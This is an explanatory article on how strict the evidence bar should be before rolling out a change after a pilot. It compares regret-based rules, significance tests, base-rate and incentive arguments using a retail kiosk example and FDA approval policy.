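# Regret and the bar for approving a rollout after a pilot experiment

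## What regret measures when a pilot decides a rollout

Organisations often test a change on a small scale before adopting it everywhere. A hospital group might try a new discharge procedure in a few wards, or a website might show a redesigned page to a fraction of its visitors. This pilot gives an estimate of how much the change helps, which managers use to decide whether to approve a rollout to the whole organisation or population. Because the estimate contains random error, they may roll out a change that does harm (a false approval, or Type I error) or keep the status quo when the change would have helped (a missed gain, or Type II error).

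People have long disagreed about how strong the evidence should be before approval. Drug regulators and most medical researchers ask for a statistically significant result. Some work in econometrics supports approving any change with a positive estimate. Other approaches base the bar on the losses each mistake would cause or on the record of past experiments, or allow managers to postpone the decision until a second study. Regret provides a common scale for comparing these positions. It is the payoff of the best option minus the payoff of the option chosen. It is zero after a right decision, and after a wrong one it equals what the organisation lost or gave up.

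### A pilot in forty stores

*Post-Experiment Decisions* (He, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a retailer that pilots self-checkout kiosks in a small set of stores and must then decide whether to install them across the chain. Suppose the chain has 400 stores and 40 take part in the pilot. Twenty of the 40, picked at random, get the kiosks, and the other twenty operate as before. Analysts then compare the average yearly profit of the two groups.

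The quantity that matters is the effect, Δ: the true gain per store from adopting the kiosks instead of keeping the status quo, net of the cost of adoption. Nobody knows Δ. The pilot yields an estimate of it, X, and the usual model is that X follows a normal distribution centred on Δ, with a standard error s:

X ~ N(Δ, s²)

If the chain repeated the same pilot many times, the estimates would form a bell curve around the true effect, with about two-thirds of them within one s of it. For a two-group experiment, *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) gives the formula s² = σ²/(π(1−π)n), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, n the number of participants and π the share of them who get the change. With 40 stores, half of them with kiosks, and a standard deviation of $32,000 in yearly profits, s is about $10,000. If we measure money in units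 of $10,000 a year per store, s = 1, an effect of +1 means kiosks earn each store an extra $10,000 a year, and an effect of −0.5 means they cost each store $5,000 a year.

Setting s to 1 loses no generality, because it just means measuring every effect in standard errors. The bell curve is an approximation based on the central limit theorem. It improves as the pilot grows, so it may be rough with 40 stores, especially if a few are very large. The model also assumes that the pilot stores respond as the other 360 would.

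The chain approves the rollout if X exceeds a bar, T, and keeps the status quo otherwise. With T = 0, the chain approves whenever the estimated effect is positive, which econometricians call the empirical success rule. With T = 1.645, the rule is a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, so if the kiosks make no difference, X still exceeds T in 5% of pilots.

### Expected regret

Take kiosks that in truth lose 0.5 per store. If the chain rolls them out, its regret is 0.5; if it turns them down, its regret is zero. With kiosks that in truth gain 1 per store, the regret of turning them down is 1 and the regret of a rollout is zero. Whatever Δ is, then, each possible pilot ends in a regret of either zero or the full size of the effect. Average over all the pilots the chain could have run at the same Δ, and the result is

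expected regret = |Δ| × chance of the wrong decision

Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, derives the same product for any choice between two options. In the normal model, the chance of a wrong decision can be calculated exactly. When Δ is positive, the wrong decision is a missed gain, with probability Φ((T − Δ)/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When Δ is negative, it is a false approval, with probability Φ((Δ − T)/s).

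For the chain, with s = 1, the two bars compare as follows.

| True effect Δ | Chance of wrong decision, T = 0 | Expected regret, T = 0 | Chance of wrong decision, T = 1.645 | Expected regret, T = 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | 0.159 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 0.154 | 1.6% | 0.008 |
| 0 | none possible | 0 | none possible | 0 |
| +0.5 | 30.9% | 0.154 | 87.4% | 0.437 |
| +1 | 15.9% | 0.159 | 74.1% | 0.741 |
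| +2 | 2.3% | 0.046 | 36.1% | 0.723 |
| +3 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 8.8% | 0.263 |

At Δ = −0.5, the stricter bar cuts regret from 0.154 to 0.008. At Δ = +1, it raises regret from 0.159 to 0.74, because a pilot this noisy clears a bar of 1.645 only about one time in four, even when the kiosks are well worth having.

Regret is largest when the true effect is of middling size, big enough to matter but small enough for the pilot to miss. When the effect is close to zero, the chain often makes the wrong decision but loses little by it. When the effect is very large, a wrong decision would lose a lot, but the pilot rarely produces an estimate on the wrong side of the bar. Manski reports the same pattern for medical trials with a yes-or-no outcome.

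The figures are per store. To get a total, *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) multiplies the same product by the number of units left for the rollout. With 360 stores outside the pilot and a true effect of +1, expected regret is about $570,000 a year with a bar of zero and about $2.7 million a year with a bar of 1.645.

Regret does not appear in any accounts, but *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this literature for applied economists, explains it in terms of compensation. If a policymaker had to compensate everyone whom a wrong decision left worse off, paying each of them the size of the effect, maximum regret would be the largest bill to expect. Opocher concedes that the bill is often hypothetical, because there may be no way to discover the mistake.

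Expected regret can hide how much regret varies between pilots. At Δ = +1 with a bar of zero, expected regret is 0.159, but 84% of pilots lead to no regret and 16% lead to a regret of 1. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) averages the square of regret instead, which gives large losses more than proportional weight. The best rules are then fractional, meaning that they give the change to a share of the population that depends on the evidence. Most of the literature uses the plain average, as do the figures here.

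### Two ways to sum up a rule

No column in the table has the lowest expected regret for every effect, and no other choice of T would either. Raising the bar always lowers the chance of approval, which reduces expected regret when the change is harmful and increases it when the change is helpful.

In the normal model, a more elaborate rule, such as one that approves certain low estimates and turns down certain higher ones, has no advantage over a bar. The bar with the same chance of approval at Δ = 0 approves helpful changes at least as often and harmful changes no more often, so its expected regret is no higher at any Δ. That leaves only the choice of T, which requires reducing a curve of regrets, one for each possible Δ, to a single number. Manski says there is no clearly best way to make such choices. Two ways are most common in the literature.

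A rule's maximum regret is its largest expected regret over all the effects considered possible, which is the peak of its curve. For a bar of zero, the curve peaks at 0.17, when the true effect is about 0.75 standard errors in either direction. For a bar of 1.645, it peaks at 0.84, when the true effect is about +1.46 standard errors. The minimax regret criterion picks the rule with the lowest peak. In this model that rule is the bar of zero, and much of the case for approving any positive estimate rests on this result.

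Manski's hypothetical cancer trial illustrates the criterion with two possible effects. Patients live one year on average with the existing treatment, and would live either a third of a year or five years with the new one. A conventional test has a 5% chance of approving the new treatment if it is worse and a 20% chance of missing it if it is better. Its regret is 0.05 × 2/3 = 1/30 of a year in the bad case and 0.20 × 4 = 4/5 of a year in the good one. Swapping the two error rates changes the regrets to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year, so the maximum drops from 4/5 to 1/5. But if the largest gain thought possible were a tenth of a year, the conventional test would have the smaller maximum regret (1/30 against 2/15). Someone therefore has to judge which effects are possible before calculating regret.

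Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, criticized worst-case reasoning with the example of an even-money bet on whether the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under the minimax rule, a person offered either side of the bet should toss a coin, although nearly everyone in the 1950s would gladly have bet against obsolescence. Savage still found the rule acceptable in practice when the most it can lose is low compared with what the alternatives might lose. Cheap, informative observations tend to lower that maximum, and a good pilot provides them.

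Unlike the coin toss, average regret uses knowledge of which effects were likely before the pilot. It weights the regret at each Δ by a prior, which is a distribution of those effects. Suppose earlier store changes suggest that a change is either a dud with Δ = −0.5 or a winner with Δ = +1. If half are winners, the average regret is 0.16 for a bar of zero and 0.37 for a bar of 1.645. If one in twenty is a winner, the stricter bar is much better, with an average regret of 0.04 against 0.15. The two bars have the same average regret when about one change in five is a winner. A prior can also be used to set the bar, as in methods that learn the prior from past experiments.

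Given a prior, minimising average regret and maximising expected payoff lead to the same bar. Average regret is the average payoff of someone who always knows the best option, minus the average payoff of the rule, and the first term is the same whichever rule the chain adopts. When rules are judged by their worst case instead, the two criteria lead to very different bars.

### Why guarding against the lowest payoff means never approving

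Instead of using regret, a cautious manager might use maximin, which picks the rule whose worst expected payoff is highest. If the status quo has a payoff of zero, the expected payoff of a bar is Δ times the chance of approval, which is negative whenever the kiosks do harm. The worst-case loss per store is 0.17 for a bar of zero, 0.008 for a bar of 1.645, and about 0.00015 for a bar of 3. This loss keeps shrinking as the bar rises but never reaches zero, because under a normal distribution a harmful change always has some small chance of clearing the bar. Maximin therefore recommends never approving anything, since that is the only policy with a worst case of exactly zero.

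The maximin chain therefore keeps its old checkouts after an estimate of +1, and it would keep them after an estimate of +10 in a pilot of ten thousand stores. Epanomeritakis and Viviano set the criterion aside for this reason. Savage illustrates the problem with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 either way. Using it loses 10 if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Even if the owner can test the ladder first, any plan that involves using it after a good result carries some risk of a loss greater than 1, so maximin requires throwing the ladder away whatever the test shows, which Savage thought absurd.

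Regret fixes the ladder case by counting what the owner gives up. Discarding a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. If the test is wrong 5% of the time either way, following it has an expected regret of 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.1 when it is sound. Both are lower than the regret of 2 from discarding a sound ladder. Similarly, if the chain never approves a rollout, its regret is 1 when Δ = +1 and 3 when Δ = +3, so its maximum regret equals the largest positive effect considered possible.

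Minimax regret can also lead to rules that ignore the data. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, constructed an example in which minimax regret disregards information and the worst-payoff criterion uses it. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) shows that minimax regret can also result in a rule that doesn't use the data when the payoff is a quantile of the outcomes, such as the profit of the median store, instead of the mean. This problem does not arise when the payoff is an average, as in the chain's case, because the minimax regret rule then follows the sign of the estimate.

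### Wald, Savage and Manski

The framework comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work on it culminated in a 1950 book. Wald treated a statistical procedure as a function from data to decisions and judged it, before any data arrive, by its average result over all the samples that might turn up. He studied maximin and averaging over a prior as criteria for choosing a procedure. Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in a 1951 article, which also complained that under maximin "no amount of relevant experimentation" might change what a person does.

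Savage recalled that Wald always stated the worst-case rule in terms of payoff and, in conversation, credited Savage with the regret version. Savage claimed little originality, because in the problems Wald regarded as typical the best available payoff is always zero, which makes the two versions the same. In a rollout decision, the best available payoff is Δ whenever the change helps, so the two versions differ.

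By the 1970s work on Wald's programme had largely stopped, apart from its Bayesian branch. Manski blames the difficulty of the mathematics and a loss of interest in decisions as the purpose of data analysis. Interest revived in econometrics with Manski's *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), which applied minimax regret to choosing treatments with data from a randomised experiment. In lecture slides Manski traces this interest to research in the 1990s on cases where even unlimited data would not settle whether a treatment helps. According to Opocher, expected regret has since become the standard measure in the econometric theory of policy choice. Medicine has not adopted it. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), Manski complains that clinical research still chooses between treatments by hypothesis tests,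 which fix the two error rates by convention and do not account for how much harm each error does.

### Neither a feeling nor a running total

The regret of a rollout rule is only a difference between two payoffs. Savage preferred the word "loss" because "regret" seemed "charged with emotion" and might lead readers to suppose that the person eventually finds out how large the difference was. Usually nobody does. If the chain turns the kiosks down, it never learns what they would have earned in the other 360 stores, and its managers may be content with a decision whose regret was large. Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden put forward in 1982, deals with the feeling. In that theory, people foresee how bad it will feel to learn that another choice would have paid better, and they change their choices to avoid it.

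Regret has another meaning in bandit problems, where the decision maker assigns customers or patients to options one after another and uses the results so far to choose the next assignment. There, regret is the shortfall from the best option, added up over every assignment from the start. A chain that moved kiosks between stores each month as sales figures came in would face a bandit problem, but the chain in the example runs one pilot of fixed size and then makes one decision for everybody.

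*How Much to Experiment?* includes the cost of the pilot as a separate term. If the true effect is +1 and the pilot lasts a year, the twenty comparison stores miss a gain of $10,000 each, or $200,000 in all, whatever bar the chain has chosen. The bar affects only what happens afterwards in the other 360 stores, where the expected regret is $570,000 or $2.7 million a year, depending on the bar.

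## The case for a strict significance test

In the kiosk example, the maximum regret of a bar of 1.645 standard errors is about five times that of a bar of zero. Drug regulators use an even higher bar, 1.96 standard errors, which is also usual in online experiments. The best arguments for such a high bar are that most proposed changes do not work and that the people who propose them often profit from approval either way. The kiosk example leaves out both of these facts.

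### The Neyman–Pearson procedure

Modern significance testing comes mainly from the statisticians Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Fisher used a test to weigh the evidence against a hypothesis. Peden and Sprenger (2021) explain in *Statistical Significance Testing in Economics* that Neyman and Pearson used it as a rule for acting that keeps wrong decisions rare over many uses.

Their procedure has a fixed order. The experimenter writes down a null hypothesis, here that the change does not help (Δ ≤ 0), and an alternative, that it does (Δ > 0). Before looking at any data, the experimenter chooses the significance level, α, which is the highest acceptable chance of approving a change with no effect. Among all the rules that keep to this limit, the procedure then selects the one with the most power. In the normal model that rule is a bar,

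T = z × s

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. It is 1.645 for a level of 5% and 1.96 for a level of 2.5%. A harmful change clears the bar less often than a change with no effect, so α limits the chance of a false approval however bad the change is. Many fields quote a two-sided level, which also counts large negative estimates as significant. A two-sided level of 5% puts the bar for approval in the same place as a one-sided level of 2.5%. Researchers usually report the result as a p-value, the chance of an estimate at least this extreme if the true effect were zero, and a p-value below the chosen level means that the estimate has cleared the bar.

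Nothing so far limits missed gains. To limit them, the experimenter chooses the smallest effect worth finding and recruits enough participants to detect it 80% of the time. With a bar of 1.96, that effect has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives the rule of thumb that each group needs 16σ²/δ² participants, where δ is the smallest effect worth finding. To find a gain of $10,000 a store when yearly profits have a standard deviation of $32,000, the retail chain would need about 164 stores in each group, or 328 of its 400. The pilot with 40 stores would detect that gain only 17% of the time.

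### What the US drug regulator requires

Federal law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug only if "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations shows that it is effective. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the FDA generally took the 1962 version of the law to require at least two successful randomised, double-blind trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one such trial together with confirmatory evidence.

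In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that FDA's default requirement for most new products would be one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was the agency's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biologics. The details are in FDA's revised draft guidance from June, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The draft is not binding. Once final, it will replace guidance from 1998.

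The draft describes two ways to get approval with a single trial. A sponsor (the company that pays for the trial and applies for approval) can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as earlier trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Otherwise it needs a "highly persuasive" trial, which typically measures an outcome such as death or irreversible illness and has consistent results across secondary outcomes and patient groups. In that case, evidence from early-phase studies can serve as the confirmation. FDA can still recommend a second trial, for example when the patients in the first do not represent the people who would take the drug.

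The usual significance level remains a one-sided 2.5%. The FDA may expect a stricter one when there is little prior reason to think the drug works, and may accept a looser one for some serious or rare diseases. The estimated effect must also be clinically meaningful, so a tiny but statistically significant benefit may not qualify. The FDA must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. In separate draft guidance on Bayesian trials from January 2026, the FDA no longer insists on a limit for Type I errors when the prior is informative (Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, 2026, *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*).

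More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had already reached the market on a single pivotal trial, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. Former senior FDA officials who spoke to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

Requiring two trials instead of one greatly reduces the chance of a false approval. If a drug does nothing, one trial at 2.5% favours it 250 times in 10,000, while two independent trials both favour it about 6 times in 10,000 (0.025 × 0.025). A single trial would need a bar of about 3.2 standard errors to be as strict. Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but argue that it matters most when companies test inert substances with little sign of promise. Because drugs now tend to have a known mechanism and measurable effects on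 the body, they consider a false positive less of a danger. Their argument therefore depends on how many of the drugs that enter trials work.

### The base-rate argument

The significance level is the chance that a useless change passes the test. The share of approved changes that are useless also depends on what fraction of proposals help (the base rate).

Suppose a company tests 1,000 proposals, of which 100 help and 900 do nothing. With a one-sided level of 2.5% and a power of 80%, the company approves 80 of the helpful changes and, on average, 22.5 of the useless ones. So 22.5 of its 102.5 approvals, or 22%, are false. Kohavi and colleagues call this share the false positive risk. If u is the share of proposals that are useless, then

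false positive risk = αu / (αu + power × (1 − u))

and here it is 0.025 × 0.9 / (0.025 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.22.

With the same proposals and the same size of pilot, other bars would give the following results.

| Bar, in standard errors | One-sided level | Useless changes approved (of 900) | Helpful changes approved (of 100) | Share of approvals that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 450 | 99.7 | 82% |
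| 1.645 | 5% | 45 | 88 | 34% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 22.5 | 80 | 22% |
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 59 | 7% |

A base rate of 10% is realistic for some companies. Kohavi and colleagues collected published success rates of online experiments and found about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, 8% for search at Airbnb, 15% at Bing and 33% at Microsoft. At 80% power, the false positive risk is 26% for Airbnb search and 6% for Microsoft. Lower power raises this risk, and at 20% power more than half of the significant results at a company with a 10% success rate are false. Kohavi adds in a comment on the paper that the Airbnb search team set its significance level at 1% and repeated any test with a p-value between 1% and 10%.

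One of their examples is a test of two landing pages that a website published as a success story. Of 82 visitors to the old page, 3 became customers. Of 75 visitors to the new page, 12 did, an increase of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. But a test this small had only about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, which is already large for a single change. With a power of 3%, the false positive risk is 63% even if a third of all proposals help. Lowering that risk to 5% would have required a p-value below 0.0016.

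The same formula applies to drugs. If 10% of the drugs that enter final trials work, a single trial at the 2.5% significance level with 80% power has a false positive risk of 22%. Requiring two such trials reduces the risk to under 1%, but only 64% of the working drugs pass instead of 80%. If half of the drugs work, a single trial has a risk of 3%. This is why the FDA's 2026 draft ties the significance level to the drug's prior chance of being effective.

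The base-rate argument, however, counts false approvals without measuring the harm they do. If all 900 useless proposals had an effect of exactly zero, a bar of zero would be better than a bar of 1.96, because it would let through 20 more helpful changes and the 450 useless ones would do no harm. A strict bar is better only if the useless changes lose something, such as the money spent installing them. In the example, the bar of 1.96 has the higher total payoff once each useless change loses more than about a seventh of a standard error, which for the kiosks would be about $1,400 per store per year.

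### The incentive argument

The height of the bar affects what people propose, which the fixed list of 1,000 proposals used so far leaves out. The most developed defence of significance testing is based on this effect. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models approval as a game between a regulator and a sponsor who knows more about the product.

The regulator moves first and commits to a public rule for approval. The sponsor, who knows the product's true effect, decides whether to pay a cost c for a trial. If the trial goes ahead, both sides see the estimate and the regulator applies the rule. Approval brings the sponsor a prize b, even if the product is useless, and brings the regulator the effect Δ. A sponsor who cares only about expected profit will run the trial if

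chance of approval × b > c

Suppose the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1,000 million. The next table gives the sponsor's expected profit for a useless product and for a good one with an effect of 2.8 standard errors.

| Bar, in standard errors | One-sided level | Expected profit, useless product | Expected profit, good product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +$450 million | +$947 million |
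| 1.28 | 10% | +$50 million | +$886 million |
| 1.645 | 5% | 0 | +$826 million |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | −$25 million | +$750 million |

If the regulator approved any drug with a positive estimate, anyone with $50 million could test a sugar pill and expect to make $450 million. At a 5% significance level, the sponsor of a useless product gains nothing from a trial, and at any lower level it loses money. A harmful product is less likely to be approved than a useless one, so its sponsor stays away too. Sponsors of good products still apply. In general, setting the significance level at c/b, the ratio of the trial's cost to the prize, deters every sponsor who knows that its product does not help.

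The bar therefore has much of its effect before there are any data. In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) describes the test as a deterrent that keeps "null hypotheses" from being tested. Sponsors cannot get round it by making repeated attempts, because they pay for each trial before seeing the outcome, and if one trial loses money on average, ten will too.

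Deterrence also makes maximin, the worst-payoff criterion, usable. Without deterrence, maximin leads a regulator to reject everything. If sponsors of harmful products never apply, the regulator's lowest expected payoff is zero, the same as if it approved nothing, and it still benefits from good products. A lower bar would let in some harmful products, and a higher bar would discourage useful ones without keeping out any more harmful ones. If the regulator in the example set a significance level of 0.1%, no sponsor would test a product whose true effect was below about 1.4 standard errors, because its chance of approval would be under 5%.

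A maximin regulator is very pessimistic, so *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, also considers a regulator with a prior over the products that sponsors might propose. This regulator always sets a lower bar than c/b implies, because lowering the bar slightly from that level attracts a few products that do very little harm and gives every good product a better chance of approval. As the share of bad products in the prior approaches 100%, the best bar rises to the one c/b implies. Tetenov thinks such pessimism may be reasonable, since anyone can invent thousands of worthless school reforms and good ideas are scarce. But nobody can check whether it is, because the worthless proposals that a strict rule deters leave no record. The success rates that companies publish have the same weakness, because they come from proposals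 made under the current bar, and a lower bar might attract worse ones.

### How strict a level do the costs justify?

The 5% level in the example depends on the numbers chosen for it. For actual drugs, Tetenov estimates that final-stage (Phase III) trials cost $119.2 million on average and that an approved drug earns an average profit of $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. The profit figure is average research spending per approved drug, which an earlier study found to be about equal to profit. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times the average, so their level is 2.7%. The conventional 2.5% is therefore about right for deterring companies from testing a useless drug that would sell that well if approved, but much stricter than necessary for a typical drug.

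The argument also applies to FDA's change of default from two pivotal trials to one. At a level of 2.5%, testing a useless drug becomes profitable once the prize exceeds 40 times the cost of the trial. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a pivotal trial, so the prize would have to exceed $1.2 billion for the cheapest trials and $6 billion for the most expensive. Under a two-trial rule, a sponsor who gave up after a failed first trial would need a prize of about 1,640 times the cost of one trial, or $49 billion for the cheapest. The two-trial rule therefore deterred the testing of useless drugs far more than necessary, but a one-trial rule could fail to deter it when a drug would have very high sales and the trial is cheap. The requirement for confirmatory evidence makes this less likely, as does a stricter level for drugs with weak prior evidence. Prasad and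 Makary expect a "surge in drug development" from the change, and the incentive argument is a reason to watch what kinds of drugs it brings.

In small markets the problem is the reverse. The reward for approval is low compared with the cost of trials, so a conventional significance level may discourage sponsors whose products would help. Tetenov notes that the Orphan Drug Act, which subsidises drugs for rare conditions, lowers that cost and raises the reward.

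### Contracts, private beliefs and several hypotheses

No single significance level can suit every sponsor. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), the statistician Stephen Bates and his co-authors give the example of a trial that costs $10 million. At the 5% level, the sponsor of a useless drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but makes $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion. Bates and his co-authors propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a contract that allows the sponsor a larger profit when the evidence is stronger, provided that a useless product is not expected to earn more than its trial cost. The simplest such contract approves the drug at the 5% level and caps the sponsor's profit at 20 times the cost of the trial, here $200 million.

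*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses the sponsor's decision to run a trial as evidence about its private beliefs. A sponsor who pays for a trial must believe that the chance of approval is at least c/b, the trial's cost divided by the prize. The chance that its product is both useless and approved is at most α. If sponsors' beliefs are accurate, the false positive risk is therefore at most α divided by c/b, or αb/c. For the $50 million trial with a $1,000 million prize, this limit is 50% at a level of 2.5% and 10% at a level of 0.5%. The regulator can calculate the limit without knowing the base rate, but it can be loose.

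Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extend the argument to trials that test several treatments or several groups of patients. Suppose the $50 million trial covers two groups and approval for each is worth $1,000 million. A useless drug then has two chances of a false approval, so at a level of 5% the sponsor would expect to make $50 million. To deter it, the regulator must test each group at 2.5%. But if the second group adds another $50 million to the cost, 5% is still enough. The general formula for the level is

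level for each test = total cost / (prize × number of tests)

If adding tests costs nothing, the right adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If cost rises in proportion to the number of tests, no adjustment is necessary. Using data on drug trials, Viviano and colleagues calculate that a level of 5% for one test should fall to 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three. The Bonferroni correction would lower it to 2.5% and 1.7%. They also studied the costs of projects submitted to the poverty research centre J-PAL between 2009 and 2021, where adding treatments raises costs only a little, and found that the right adjustment was close to Bonferroni. Their formula also implies that larger trials should face a looser level because they cost more, but few regulators follow this.

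Sponsors also choose how large a trial to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) adds this choice, along with products that vary in how well they work, and finds that the regulator's significance level then has a more complicated relationship to the resulting error rates.

### Error control as a preference

Another defence relies on neither base rates nor incentives. According to Epanomeritakis and Viviano, Andrews and Chen (2025) assume that the decision maker wants to control Type I errors, then look for decisions that are approximately optimal apart from a small probability of error. For example, the manager of the retail chain might want to tell the board that a kiosk programme with no benefit had at most a 2.5% chance of approval. A bar of 1.96 gives that assurance whatever the true effect, without a prior.

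The approach shows people with this preference how to act on it, but does little to justify treating a false approval as so much worse than a missed gain of the same size. A board that cared only about total profits would have no reason to want assurance against false approvals.

### Where the argument stops

Tetenov shares Manski's complaint that hypothesis tests ignore how much harm each error does. A test gives the same weight to approving a very slightly worse treatment as to approving a "gravely inferior" one. A chain that can remove a new sign in an afternoon and a regulator considering a drug with irreversible side effects would both use a critical value of 1.96. Under minimax regret, a one-sided 5% test is the best rule only if a loss from a false approval counts 102 times as much as an equally large missed gain. The FDA partly compensates for this elsewhere, since it may require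 a larger and more certain benefit from a riskier drug.

In the incentive argument, the size of the harm does not matter because sponsors of harmful products never apply. That reasoning holds only where there is a sponsor to deter. The retail chain in the example pays for its own pilot and bears the loss if the kiosks fail, so its managers have no motive to test kiosks they know are useless. The case would be different if the kiosk manufacturer paid for the pilot and earned money from every installation.

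The incentive argument applies inside a company when the proposer is a team whose bonuses depend on how many changes it launches, but it doesn't justify 1.96 in particular. Online tests take little effort to run, and if a launch is worth 1,000 times the effort of a test to the team, the significance level has to be 0.1%, a bar of 3.1 standard errors. The company would probably do better to change the bonuses than to raise the bar that far.

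The regulator also has to know what the trial costs the company and what the company would earn from approval. Tetenov had only averages for these, and says that both vary a lot between drugs.

The right bar also depends on how much the sponsor knows. If it knows no more than the regulator, the regulator learns nothing from its decision to apply, and the bar again depends on base rates and losses. If the sponsor knows the effect exactly and good products earn more than useless ones, the trial result becomes almost irrelevant. Tetenov shows that the regulator could then approve anyone willing to spend as much on a trial as a useless product would earn, whatever the data showed.

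Most sponsors fall between these extremes, with some idea of whether the product works. Tetenov proves that the level c/b still protects the regulator, as long as the sponsor's prize does not rise faster and faster with the product's quality. If it does, products that are unlikely to work can be worth testing. In one of Tetenov's examples, approval is worth nothing to the sponsor if the product is harmful, 1 if it has no effect and 10 if it is good, and the trial costs 0.5. The formula gives a level of 50%. If a sponsor thinks the product has a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being harmful, it expects to make 0.34 from a trial, and the regulator's expected loss is 0.06. Drug sales are very uneven, so some sponsors may well face a prize like this.

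## The case for approving any positive estimate

Manski and the econometricians who followed him argue that the bar should be zero for an organisation like the retail chain, which has no sponsors to deter. Under this rule, called the empirical success rule, the chain installs the kiosks if the pilot estimates any gain, even one far too small to be statistically significant. Their argument combines an objection to significance tests with a proof that no other rule has a lower maximum regret.

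### Manski's critique of testing

Manski and Tetenov raise two objections to hypothesis tests beyond the complaint that they ignore how much harm each mistake does. First, the theory of testing doesn't explain why a trial should tolerate a 10% to 20% chance of a missed gain but only a 5% chance of a false approval. Second, tests compare only two treatments, although doctors often have several to choose from. Manski thinks the use of tests survives because medical students learn little statistics and because the biostatisticians, journals and funders who vet research insist on it.

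A test with high power at one effect size can still have larger expected losses at another. *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) considers a trial with 309 patients per group, which gives a 5% test 80% power to detect a 10-point rise in the share of patients who recover. At that effect, the test misses the improvement 20% of the time, so expected regret is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2 fewer recoveries per 100 patients. But the maximum regret is 0.034, at a smaller rise of about 6 points, which the test misses more than half the time.

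Manski also discusses an early trial of lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received standard care alone. The estimated reduction in deaths was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 17.3-point reduction to a 5.7-point increase. Because their estimates were not statistically significant, the investigators concluded that "no benefit was observed", and American treatment guidelines later described the findings as negative.

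Manski regards this as an elementary mistake. An interval that includes zero is not evidence that the effect is zero, and in this trial a reduction of 11.6 points fits the data as well as no reduction. The test also favored standard care unless the evidence against it was strong. That makes sense when doctors know that standard care works well, but in early 2020 nobody had a good treatment for the disease.

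The estimated reduction was about one standard error, so the empirical success rule would have favoured the drugs. They turned out not to work. In October 2020 the RECOVERY trial in Britain, which compared the drugs with usual care in about 5,000 patients, reported that 23% of those on lopinavir–ritonavir died within 28 days, compared with 22% of those on usual care. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because every rule gets some decisions wrong and expected regret already counts them.

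### Why no other rule has a lower maximum regret

Under the empirical success rule, the chain makes the wrong decision when the estimate and the true effect fall on opposite sides of zero. In the normal model the chance of this is the same for a helpful change as for an equally harmful one, so

expected regret = |Δ| × Φ(−|Δ|/s)

If d stands for |Δ|/s and φ for the height of the standard normal curve, calculus puts the peak of this regret curve where

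Φ(−d) = d × φ(d)

Expected regret is largest at d ≈ 0.75, where the chain decides wrongly about 23% of the time. That regret is 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17 standard errors. With a standard error of $10,000, the worst cases are kiosks that gain or lose about $7,500 per store a year, and the maximum expected regret is about $1,700 per store a year.

To show that no other rule has a lower maximum, suppose the chain knew that the effect was either +a or −a, where a = 0.75s, and thought the two equally likely. Once it has the estimate X, the odds that the kiosks help are the height at X of a bell curve centred on +a, divided by the height at X of one centred on −a. The ratio simplifies to

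odds = exp(2aX/s²)

These odds are better than even only when X is positive. Since the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size, the chain does best by approving whenever X is above zero, which is the empirical success rule. Even weak evidence is enough to justify approval. For example, an estimate of +$2,000 gives odds of 1.35 to 1, or a 57% chance that the kiosks help, and the expected gain from approval is about $1,100 per store.

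So under this prior, the empirical success rule has the lowest average regret of any rule. Its expected regret is 0.17s at both effects, so its average is also 0.17s. Any other rule must average at least 0.17s over the two effects, so its expected regret is at least 0.17s at one of them. The empirical success rule's expected regret never exceeds 0.17s, so no rule has a lower maximum.

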